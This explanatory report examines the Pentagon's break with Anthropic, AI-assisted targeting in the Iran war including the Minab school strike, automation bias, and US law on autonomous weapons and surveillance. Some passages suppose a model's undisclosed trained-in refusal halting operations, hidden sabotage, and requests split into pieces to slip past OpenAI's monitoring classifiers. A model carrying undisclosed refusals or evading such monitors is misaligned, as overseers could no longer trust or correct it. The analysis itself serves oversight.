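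The risk of hidden behavior in a model applies to every supplier. The government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon audited its installed copies for tampering, but its lawyers never claimed that the audit had found any. Michael Mongan, representing Anthropic, argued that a real saboteur would have promised the Pentagon anything and then quietly sabotaged the model. His argument is persuasive about sabotage, but less so about a company that trains in a refusal because it honestly thinks the refusal is right, and forgets or declines to mention it. Such a refusal could interrupt an operation even if nobody at the company had touched the system.

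By its own account, OpenAI can run and update classifiers on a live classified system. That is much closer to the power Michael feared than anything Anthropic ever had, yet the Pentagon accepted it in the same week that it designated Anthropic for supposedly having that power. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if OpenAI needs permission for each change. Since Trump's June order against unapproved changes by suppliers, OpenAI's right to update the classifiers may be closer to a right to propose updates.

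### Seven months to replace Claude

A supplier's power also depends on how long the customer needs to replace it. The 180-day period in the Pentagon's removal order ended in early September. The order covered "all DoW systems and networks" and contractors' work for the military.

In March the Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command was using Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Hegseth's order banning Claude allowed this use, because it required Anthropic to keep supplying the military during the transition, though Biddle, who relays the report, writes that it happened despite the ban.

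Progress was slow at first. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). At the July hearing Harlow gave 30 September as the completion date. On 10 September Michael gave Vincent and other reporters his estimate of 90 per cent. The BBC reported on 5 October, 220 days after Trump's order, that the use had ended.

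Michael did not say what the 90 per cent measured, which could be systems, users or requests. One system that is hard to replace may handle more work than ten that are easy to replace. No outside body has confirmed that the removal is complete, and officials have not explained how the removal applies to the National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos.

Even so, the timeline suggests that the Pentagon was partly right to fear depending on Anthropic. It had an order from the president, several willing suppliers and a strong wish to leave, and it still needed more than seven months. A supplier able to cut the service in March could have disrupted a war. But Anthropic could not cut the service, and it offered to keep its models available. It had promised on 26 February that they would remain available "for as long as required" if the Pentagon moved to another provider. After the designation,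 it offered them "at nominal cost", with continuing help from its engineers. Anthropic arguably gave up little by making this offer, since it could not take its model back and Trump had threatened it with prosecution, but those constraints also show how little it could have done if it had wanted to leave.

Anthropic's political relationship with the Pentagon collapsed on 27 February, and the military then used its model in a war that the company could not observe. If Anthropic had wanted to withdraw because of a breach, it could have recalled its engineers and refused to deliver new versions, but the installed copies would have kept working and slowly fallen behind newer models. A contract can require the customer to delete the model, but a developer that no longer trusts the customer would still depend on it to do so. OpenAI could probably leave faster because it runs part of the service.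 The government might not let it leave in the middle of a war, however, given that Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act over a contract term.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The closest real test of whether a supplier can detect military misuse and act on it took place in Israel. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military that spring, after employee protests, and said it found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers.

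After the Guardian's article, Microsoft hired outside lawyers for a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's privacy commitments did not allow the reviewers to read the customer's data, so they worked from the company's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. From these, the reviewers confirmed some of what the Guardian had reported, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

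Microsoft could stop the use fairly easily because the data was on its own machines in an ordinary commercial cloud. But it had trouble detecting the use, and a first review missed it. The Guardian later reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, so Microsoft acted late. Microsoft kept other business with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity work.

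Part of this could carry over to an American classified network. Amazon and Microsoft presumably keep some records of how much computing and storage each customer uses there, and a cleared employee might notice a sudden jump and ask questions without reading any prompts. But journalists made Microsoft look a second time, and anyone who gave them similar information about an American classified network would risk prosecution under the Espionage Act. Microsoft's customer was also foreign and had no power to make the company continue.

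### Models that the government can replace

If the main problem is dependence on one supplier, the government can build systems that let it switch models easily. Wei and Shu propose a layer of government-owned software between the users and the models. It would choose a model for each request, turn the answer into a standard format, apply the government's own rules and send serious cases to a person for approval. It would also record the model's version, the prompt, any rule the request triggered, what people changed and what happened afterwards. If no approved model were available, the system would fall back to a simpler way of working. Their test is whether a mission could continue after one supplier changed its policy or withdrew.

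The Pentagon would have failed that test in March. It would do better now that both ChatGPT and Grok are in Palantir's Maven. Replacing Claude with other models ended the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic, but it still depends on Palantir, whose software directs the requests and probably holds many of the logs. By Wei and Shu's argument, the government needs to own that layer most.

A standard log would help oversight too. Today an inspector who wanted to compare Claude's answers in March with ChatGPT's in September might have to reconcile the records of several companies. With one government format, she could put the same question to both models and see which had made more mistakes. She would still have to test each new model separately, because the models are not interchangeable. Michael told reporters that Maven's users found Grok much faster than ChatGPT or Claude. A standard format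 can even hide differences between models, because answers logged at 80 per cent confidence may be right at very different rates from one model to another.

The larger weakness is that the design protects the government from its suppliers but does not protect anyone else from the government. Wei and Shu list a supplier's restrictions among the threats. Software that can replace one model with another can also pass a refused request from ChatGPT to Grok and then to an open model until one answers. Two additions would not stop the military from getting around a refusal, but they would leave a record of it. The software should log every refusal and require a named officer to approve sending the request elsewhere, and someone outside the chain of command, such as GAO's cleared auditors, should receive a copy of the log.

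Wei and Shu withhold the inner workings of their system as trade secrets, so their paper is more useful as a checklist for buyers than as a design.

### What evidence would settle it

The "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract is the most useful document for judging what the company can see. The government could release the parts covering who reads the classifiers' alerts and whom they may tell, without revealing how the classifiers work. It would be even more useful for cleared reviewers to send mock forbidden requests, both directly to the model and in pieces through Maven, and then ask OpenAI which ones it had noticed. If OpenAI caught the direct requests but missed the pieces, its claim to verify its red lines would hold only for users who make forbidden requests directly.

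To show whether it can cut off access, OpenAI could suspend a test account and publish how long that took and whose approval it needed. The Pentagon could tell Congress which systems took longest to move off Claude, and whether it has deleted the old copies or only switched them off.

The question Amodei could not answer may be the easiest to settle. If Maven's logs from the day of the Minab strike still exist, an investigator with a security clearance could search them for requests that mention the site and see whether Claude answered any.

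## Does human control hold when AI proposes targets?

A search of Maven's logs might show whether Claude had a role at Minab, but it would not show whether the officers who approved the strike had time to spot a mistake in the file. The Pentagon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accept that people remain responsible for the use of force. In practice, that responsibility depends on whether the person approving a target has enough time, information and authority to reject it.

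### What the military did with AI in 2026

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude in the operation, through Palantir. Anonymous sources told Axios that the military used Claude during the raid as well as in planning it. They did not describe Claude's task, which could have been anything from translating radio traffic to tracking guards. Anthropic would not discuss it. The reports suggest that the military used Claude during a live operation, but they do not explain how anyone checked its answers.

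Officials have disclosed more about the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. The international law blog Völkerrechtsblog gives a figure of nearly 2,000 for the first four days, and the online encyclopedia doc.surf cites the American military for 6,000 in two weeks. These figures suggest that the pace fell after the first day to between 300 and 450 targets a day, but they may not be comparable, because some may include Israeli strikes and others only American ones.

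Brian Hudson, citing Reuters, writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" could mean that Maven proposed the target, or only that officers followed the aircraft on its map.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He also said people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

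Claude's part in the campaign is less clear. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) cites press accounts that describe Claude as Central Command's main AI tool, used for intelligence assessments and battle simulations as well as the target identification reported in March. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Both descriptions may refer to the same work. An officer still has to investigate a point of interest, nominate it as a target and get approval to strike it. But the model affects what officers look at. If it highlights 50 buildings out of 10,000, they will probably never examine the rest.

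### How many minutes a reviewer has

Maven appeals to the military partly because it lets a small staff do the work of a large one. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, examines how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven. It came out shortly before Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership. Probasco found that about 20 people with Maven could do targeting work comparable to that of a cell of some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people shared the work equally, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. The hourly figure was a goal, and it may be the origin of doc.surf's statement that Maven can produce 1,000 target packages in an hour.

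An invented example gives reviewers more time than that. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in a day and 20 reviewers work 12 hours each. Between them they have 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes per target, if nobody takes a break and only one person looks at each file. If the software proposes 5,000 targets, they have under three minutes for each. In that time a reviewer should find out:

- what is at the location now, and how old the newest image or report is;
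- whether the sources are independent or all repeat the same old database entry;
- whether the site is on the no-strike list, which covers places such as hospitals and schools;
- who is likely to be there, or next door, at the planned hour;
- how far the blast will reach, and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain;
- whether the software's summary matches the documents behind it.

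Studying one fresh satellite image could use up most of the 14 minutes. In three minutes she can read the summary and perhaps open one document, so although she still presses the button, she is mostly trusting the software.

Planners have much more time for targets they prepare before a war. With 30 days instead of one, the same 20 people would have more than seven hours for each of the 1,000 targets. Officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. But they reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, which gave reviewers many more files to check with less time left.

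Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small". He gave no figures, and the Pentagon has published none. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list, so reviewers were probably under the most pressure in the first days.

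### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said the strike killed at least 175 people, most of them children. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Within two weeks, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to anonymous officials who spoke to the Times and to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

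The Times gave the fullest account of how it happened. The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door, which Iran's Revolutionary Guards run. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it a military target, and officers at Central Command used that data to set the coordinates. Officers are supposed to check old target data against newer imagery. Satellite pictures showed public entrances, blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Google Earth images show a play area as early as 2017.

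In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts for users to re-verify old intelligence, but officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, nobody caught the mistake because people overrode a correct warning from the software.

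No published finding establishes that AI played a part. Military investigators looked into whether an AI model or other data software was to blame, and officials told the Times in March that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. O'Connor wrote in November that media reports had also attributed the strike to "an over-reliance on AI", but he did not identify a system or describe what it did. CNN's sources, as The New Arab relayed them, did not say that AI generated the alerts. Since the wrong label was already in the agency's data, officers could have made this mistake with or without Claude.

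In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission judged the strike more harshly, finding "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission concluded that American forces aimed at the building and did not hit it by accident while attacking the base. It called the failure to recognise a school "beyond mere negligence" and found that the United States acted recklessly. A preliminary American assessment reported by CBS News held that the United States did not intentionally target the school. Both can be true if officers wrongly believed the building was military and did not know children were inside.

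The Pentagon still had not released its own findings by late November. A U.S. official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school, according to a reconstruction published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike. The investigators may therefore already know who dismissed the alerts and whether anyone used an AI summary of the file.

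### Experiments on people who check AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Experiments on officers approving real targets do not appear to be public, so the evidence comes from volunteers in simulations and from other professions.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, is the study that comes closest to targeting. Volunteers briefly saw images marked as enemy or civilian, judged from memory which was which, heard a robot's answer, and then decided whether to fire a simulated drone missile. The robot's answers were random. When its answer differed from theirs, the 135 people who took part in person changed their minds 58 per cent of the time, and the 423 online did so 67 per cent of the time. The design encouraged deference because the volunteers could not look at the image again,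 whereas an officer can reopen the file if she has time.

Training may not be enough to stop people from relying too heavily on AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2025 paper by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan received 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The doctors then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six answers. Those doctors averaged 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

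The doctors had about 12 minutes per case, close to the 14 minutes in the invented example. But the trial was small, and a good system would be wrong in far fewer than half its answers. Rarer errors could do less damage overall, though people may stop looking for them.

A little knowledge of AI may make people more likely to rely on it too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. They report in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) that people with no background in AI tended to distrust it, people with a little tended to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those with the most experience. The participants were members of the public, and professional image analysts might behave differently.

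The effort of rejecting a suggestion also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues tested this on 2,784 people who checked AI labels on images. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct any error they flagged. Paying for accuracy made no consistent difference, and people sceptical of AI caught more mistakes. The stakes were trivial compared with a missile strike, but effort probably affects military decisions in the same way. A busy headquarters will dismiss a lot of warnings if an officer can dismiss one with a click but needs an hour to act on it.

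The Pentagon could test whether its own reviewers catch bad target proposals. Airport X-ray machines occasionally show screeners a fake image of a weapon to check whether they notice it. A targeting system could likewise insert false proposals, such as a clinic still labeled as a military site, and remove them before anyone could order a strike. If reviewers approved most of them, commanders would know that the required approval step was not working.

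### The case that AI can reduce civilian harm

Supporters of military AI reply that people make terrible mistakes without it. In 1988, for example, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Software could compare every old target record with recent imagery across thousands of sites, which no staff could do by hand. Such a check might have caught the error at Minab.

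Central Command appears to agree. After the strike, it tightened its targeting procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Verification is probably the best use of AI in targeting, since a false alarm takes up only some of an analyst's time. If the AI misses an error, the staff are no worse off than before, provided they keep doing their own checks.

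The Air Force has some evidence that software can plan better than people under time pressure. In one of its DASH exercises, it judged 97 per cent of the best software's plans workable, compared with 48 per cent of those from human crews, who took about 19 minutes. These are the Air Force's own figures, and the exercise tested battle management, not whether software or people are better at recognising a school.

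Evidence from real strikes is much weaker. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's image recognition arrived there in December 2017. It used records from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, and found no sign that Maven had reduced harm. Airwars documented 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to 0.5.

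That does not show that Maven caused the increase. President Trump had recently declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. The military also keeps secret which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare them with other strikes. The figures do make it hard to claim that early AI targeting protected civilians, but they cover image recognition, not language models.

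Software can correctly detect a vehicle and still contribute to a civilian's death, because someone must still establish who is in it. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men inside died, and a survivor lost an arm. He said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim.

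Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He also said militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

The Pentagon's civilian harm plan of August 2022 included instructions to use AI to minimise risk, and the department hired about 166 people for the wider effort, according to Lawfare. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports current and former officials as saying that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. The officials may overrate a programme they supported, but the administration can't easily argue that AI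 makes war safer for civilians after closing the office meant to ensure that it does.

### Who answers for an AI-assisted strike

Criminal responsibility falls on people, and the law judges them by what they knew or should have known at the time. A commander answers for her own decision and, in some circumstances, for crimes by subordinates that she failed to prevent. The companies' duties come mostly from their contracts.

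| Party | What it controls | What might put it at fault | What an inquiry would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Whether to strike, and how much checking comes first | Approving without proper checks, or setting a pace that makes them impossible | Time of approval, the file as she saw it, and any order to skip checks |
| Operator or analyst | Whether the evidence supports the target | Ignoring a warning or skipping a required check | Documents opened, time spent, and warnings dismissed, with reasons |
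| Intermediary, such as Palantir | How the software ranks, displays and flags information | Hiding the age of data, or making warnings easy to miss | Software version, settings and a copy of the screen |
| Developer, such as Anthropic | How the model behaves, and what customers learn about its weaknesses | Concealing a known failure | Model version, prompt, answer and earlier test results |

The table leaves out the intelligence agency that maintains the target data, though that agency may have mattered more than any company at Minab. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three people. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. That mistake happened without AI, but a language model adds another stage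 at which people can assume someone else has checked the target.

When a strike based on an AI summary kills civilians, blame is hard to assign because everyone involved may have acted reasonably. The analyst may have trusted a model whose summaries had been right 500 times, her commander may have trusted the analyst, and the developer may have warned that the model makes mistakes. The commander who set the pace of strikes is probably the right person to question first, because she could have added reviewers or struck fewer targets.

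Failing to take precautions is not automatically a war crime, but the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, argues that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of the intent or recklessness that a war crime requires. An ignored alert would therefore be important evidence, because it shows that someone had been warned of the risk. American military law also allows punishment for neglect of duty, which is easier to prove than recklessness. Another Lawfare article argues that the Minab inquiry should look beyond the officers who handled the file and also consider Hegseth's cuts to the civilian harm programme.

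An inquiry would need more than the model's logs. If Claude had accurately summarised a target file that contained a wrong label, its log would show no error. Investigators would have to trace the label to the agency that wrote it, find any newer images that existed at the time, and establish who could have opened them. They would also need the files that reviewers rejected. If reviewers had approved 999 of 1,000 proposals, investigators would want to know whether the software was very accurate or the reviewers had approved files without reading them.

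Hudson wants a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Commanders would resist pausing mid-campaign, and they would have some reason to, since the enemy would not pause. They would have much less reason to resist a rule that automatically preserved every record of the strike and sent a copy to the inspector general the same day.

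## Does existing law already forbid what the red lines forbid?

A complete record of a strike or a search helps an investigator only if some rule forbade what happened. The effect of the contracts also depends on what the law forbids. A developer that accepts "any lawful use" gives up very little if the law already prohibits autonomous killing and mass surveillance of Americans. If the law does not, Anthropic's two red lines prohibited uses that no other rule does.

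### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not ban them. Its most recent public text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen.

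If an officer sends a drone to destroy a particular column of tanks, the drone is semi-autonomous under the directive, even if it finds the column and times the shot itself. If she tells it to destroy any tank of a certain model within ten kilometres, it is autonomous, because a model of tank is too general to count as a specific group.

Both kinds of weapon must let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and Astral Codex Ten notes that the government has called it "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ from one weapon to another. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the phrase does not require a person to authorise every attack. An officer could exercise the required judgment when she decides to launch the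 weapon, and never see the target it picks. Many people think a person must authorise each attack, and the paper says an Army colonel working on defences against drones was "simply wrong" to say so in 2021.

The directive is still misunderstood. In June 2026 a Pentagon official cited it when saying that a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may accurately describe what the military does, but the directive does not require it.

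For most autonomous weapons, the directive requires two rounds of senior approval. Before formal development, the weapon needs approval from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the under secretary for policy, and the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic. Before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition takes Michael's place among the approvers. These officials check the testing, the legal review and the risk to people who are not targets. The weapon must also stop or get further instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. A substantial change to the algorithms requires a new review, so putting a different AI model into an approved weapon could require one.

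Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking objects rather than people. The drone swarm in Michael's negotiations with Anthropic would normally fall under this exception. The deputy secretary can waive the review for other weapons "in cases of urgent military need".

The Pentagon said that no weapon had needed the review as of 2019, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson would not discuss any particular weapon. The public therefore cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon, or how often officials have waived it. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive also does not apply to the CIA, which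 has carried out drone strikes.

These rules largely don't cover software such as Maven. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and it allows a semi-autonomous weapon to suggest and rank targets as long as an operator keeps control over choosing them. It sets no minimum time for that choice, so a reviewer who has 72 seconds per target still counts as the person who selected it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July, argues that a new definition would be needed to treat the whole chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon.

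### A policy the Pentagon can rewrite

Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy rather than a law passed by Congress, so the secretary can change it without a vote. President Trump's June memorandum gave Hegseth until about 3 September to issue an update, and the White House now requires a review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it. Congress may know which, because earlier defence acts require the Pentagon to tell congressional committees about changes.

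Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried about the short deadline. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent autonomous weapons, or software that recommends targets, from causing attacks on American troops. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it fields, but he saw an opportunity for Congress to write the human role into law.

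### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict binds American forces whatever the directive contains. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid causing civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military gain, and take feasible precautions. These rules prohibit some uses of autonomous weapons. A drone that targets one model of tank might comply in an empty desert, but probably would not in a town, where it cannot tell whether a school bus is parked beside the tank.

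Lawyers disagree about whether a weapon can meet these rules without a person judging each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers human judgment "essential" for complying with them. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual states that the rules impose duties on people, not weapons, so a commander can comply by deciding carefully where and when to release a weapon. No treaty that binds the United States settles the matter.

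Benjamin Wittes, the editor of Lawfare, doubts that fully autonomous weapons would pass a legal review today (*The Situation*, 2026). He suspects that this half of the dispute is "largely or entirely hypothetical", because the military does not use such weapons. That depends on the definition, since some warships have missile defences that can fire by themselves while a sailor supervises. But he is probably right about language models, since nobody has shown that they direct American weapons without a person. Anthropic's red line was broader than existing law, which forbids only particular attacks with fully autonomous weapons and not the whole category.

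### The main rules on surveillance

Michael argues that the Pentagon needs no further restriction on surveillance because the law and its own policies already bar mass surveillance of Americans. But "mass surveillance" has no fixed meaning in American law. As examples, Wittes says the Pentagon may film everyone who walks up to its doors and compare their faces with images of known terrorists, but may not target Americans' communications in bulk without warrants.

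The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so investigators usually need a warrant from a judge. Courts long held that people lose most of this protection for records they hand to a company, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception and required a warrant before the government could compel a phone company to hand over seven days of a customer's location history. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it extended that reasoning to much shorter periods. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the Court said that even a brief record could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

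The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 covers spying inside the United States for intelligence purposes. To wiretap an American suspected of working for a foreign power, the government needs an order from a special court that meets in secret. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual orders. Agencies also obtain the messages Americans send to those foreigners, and can later search for those messages. In 2015 Congress banned bulk collection of Americans' records under the Act.

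Executive Order 12333 governs most other intelligence work, including collection overseas. Under it, the Pentagon's intelligence units follow procedures that the attorney general approves. The 2016 procedures treat information that anyone can buy as "publicly available", so a unit may collect it about Americans for an authorised mission. A unit may not collect information solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects, such as a peaceful protest. A president can change the order without Congress.

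The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which limits military policing, would normally stop troops from arresting protesters. The best-known exception is the Insurrection Act. Another law expressly allows the military to share with civilian police information that it gathers during its normal operations.

### Data that the government buys

Many phone apps record where their users go and sell the information to data brokers, who resell it. Government lawyers argue that *Carpenter*'s warrant requirement applies only when an agency compels a company to hand over records, so an agency can buy the same records without a warrant. The Supreme Court has not ruled on this argument.

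The Pentagon admits that it buys such data but has not revealed how much. Just Security lists the known cases. In 2020 Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The 2015 ban on bulk collection does not cover these purchases, and EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* describes them as a way around it.

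Before language models existed, analysts combined such data by matching a name or phone number across databases. A language model can also read unsorted material, such as posts and transcripts. In studies that Just Security cites, models matched anonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and inferred people's politics from text that did not mention politics. Removing names from a dataset therefore protects people less than it used to.

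### A million phones and one protest

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence unit buys a month of location records for a million phones in one city. It asks a model to list and profile everyone who attended a Saturday protest. The software finds 12,000 phones near the protest that afternoon. It works out where each phone is kept overnight, matches the addresses to names, and gives the model each person's public posts to summarise.

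| Step | Main rule | What the unit's lawyers could argue | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the records | Fourth Amendment | A willing sale is not a search | The unit compelled a phone company to supply them, which would require a warrant |
| List phones at the protest | Pentagon procedures under Executive Order 12333 | The unit was looking for a threat to a nearby base | The unit had no purpose except to monitor the protest |
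| Match phones to names | The intelligence agencies' 2024 framework for purchased data | The agency has applied the safeguards it thinks necessary | The agency's own rules require more for sensitive data |
| Write and keep profiles | Privacy Act of 1974 | The profiles belong to an authorised law enforcement activity | No statute or authorised investigation covers them |
| Give the list to police | Posse Comitatus Act | Sharing information is not enforcing the law | Soldiers use the list to make arrests |

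Lawyers disagree most about the first step, and a court could accept either side's argument. *Chatrie* began when police investigating a robbery asked Google which phones had been nearby, which is almost the same as asking who was at the protest. Critics argue that people have the same privacy interest in their movements however the government obtains the records. The government can answer that the Constitution limits what officials do, and that buying something on an open market is not a search.

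The Privacy Act is probably the strongest legal obstacle to the profiles. It generally forbids agencies from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights. But its exception for law enforcement is broad, and lawyers disagree about how far it extends to intelligence work. The 2024 framework, which calls for extra care with "sensitive" data, is weaker because each agency decides whether a dataset contains a "substantial" amount of information about Americans and which safeguards to use.

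A foreign connection would help the unit at nearly every step. If an organiser had received money from a foreign group that the government calls terrorist, the unit could claim an intelligence purpose for studying the organiser's contacts, but it would still have trouble justifying profiles of all 12,000 people. If officials wrote down that they wanted to know who opposed the president, the case against them would be strong.

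Before language models, the labor required was also an obstacle. If an analyst needed half an hour for each profile, 12,000 profiles would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. A model could write them in a day, though many would be wrong. For example, if a quarter of the phones belonged to residents, waiters and passers-by, the list would include 3,000 people who did not attend.

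Anthropic's red line would probably have forbidden this use, as would OpenAI's March wording, which mentions purchased data. Wittes would narrow Anthropic's rule to cover covert data gathering but not analysis of data the government already holds lawfully. That would allow harmless work on health or economic statistics, but it would also let Claude write the profiles, the step where it does most of its damage in this example.

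### Who decides what is lawful in secret

The unit's lawyers would decide first. They could refer a hard question to the Pentagon's general counsel, who could ask the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. That office's opinions in practice bind the executive branch, and it can keep them secret. The surveillance court would probably never see the case, because it reviews surveillance under the 1978 Act, not purchases. It usually hears only from the government, although since 2015 it has been able to appoint an outside lawyer when a case raises a new question.

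Ordinary courts rarely get involved, because a person must show that the government's action harmed her before she can sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain to intercept their messages. A protester on the secret list would have the same problem. She might learn she was on it if prosecutors used the data against her, but an agency that only wanted to watch her would never need to tell her. Even a developer suing to enforce its contract might fail, since Gantt expects that federal courts would be "deeply reluctant" to stop a president from using AI in military operations.

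Almost all of these reviewers considered the phone records programme that followed the September 2001 attacks. The Office of Legal Counsel first accepted that President George W. Bush could authorise mass collection of Americans' phone and internet records without warrants. Other Justice Department officials later objected, and in 2004 several threatened to resign. The government then moved the programme under the surveillance court, which approved the collection of phone records from 2006. The public learned of the programme from Edward Snowden's leak in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute the government relied on had never authorised it.

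### Whether these rules are enough

People who think existing law suffices can point out that the Justice Department's lawyers rebelled and that Congress ended the programme. Officials who intercept Americans' calls illegally can go to prison. The Supreme Court has now extended privacy in location data twice, and if it applies the same reasoning to government purchases of such data, every "any lawful use" contract will immediately stop permitting them. Congress has also considered the subject. In 2024 the House passed a bill to ban many such purchases, but the Senate did not take it up, so a supplier that bans them is imposing a rule that Congress has so far declined to adopt. On weapons, commanders have their own reasons to want a system that hits the right target, and the law punishes people who attack civilians whether or not they used a machine to do it.

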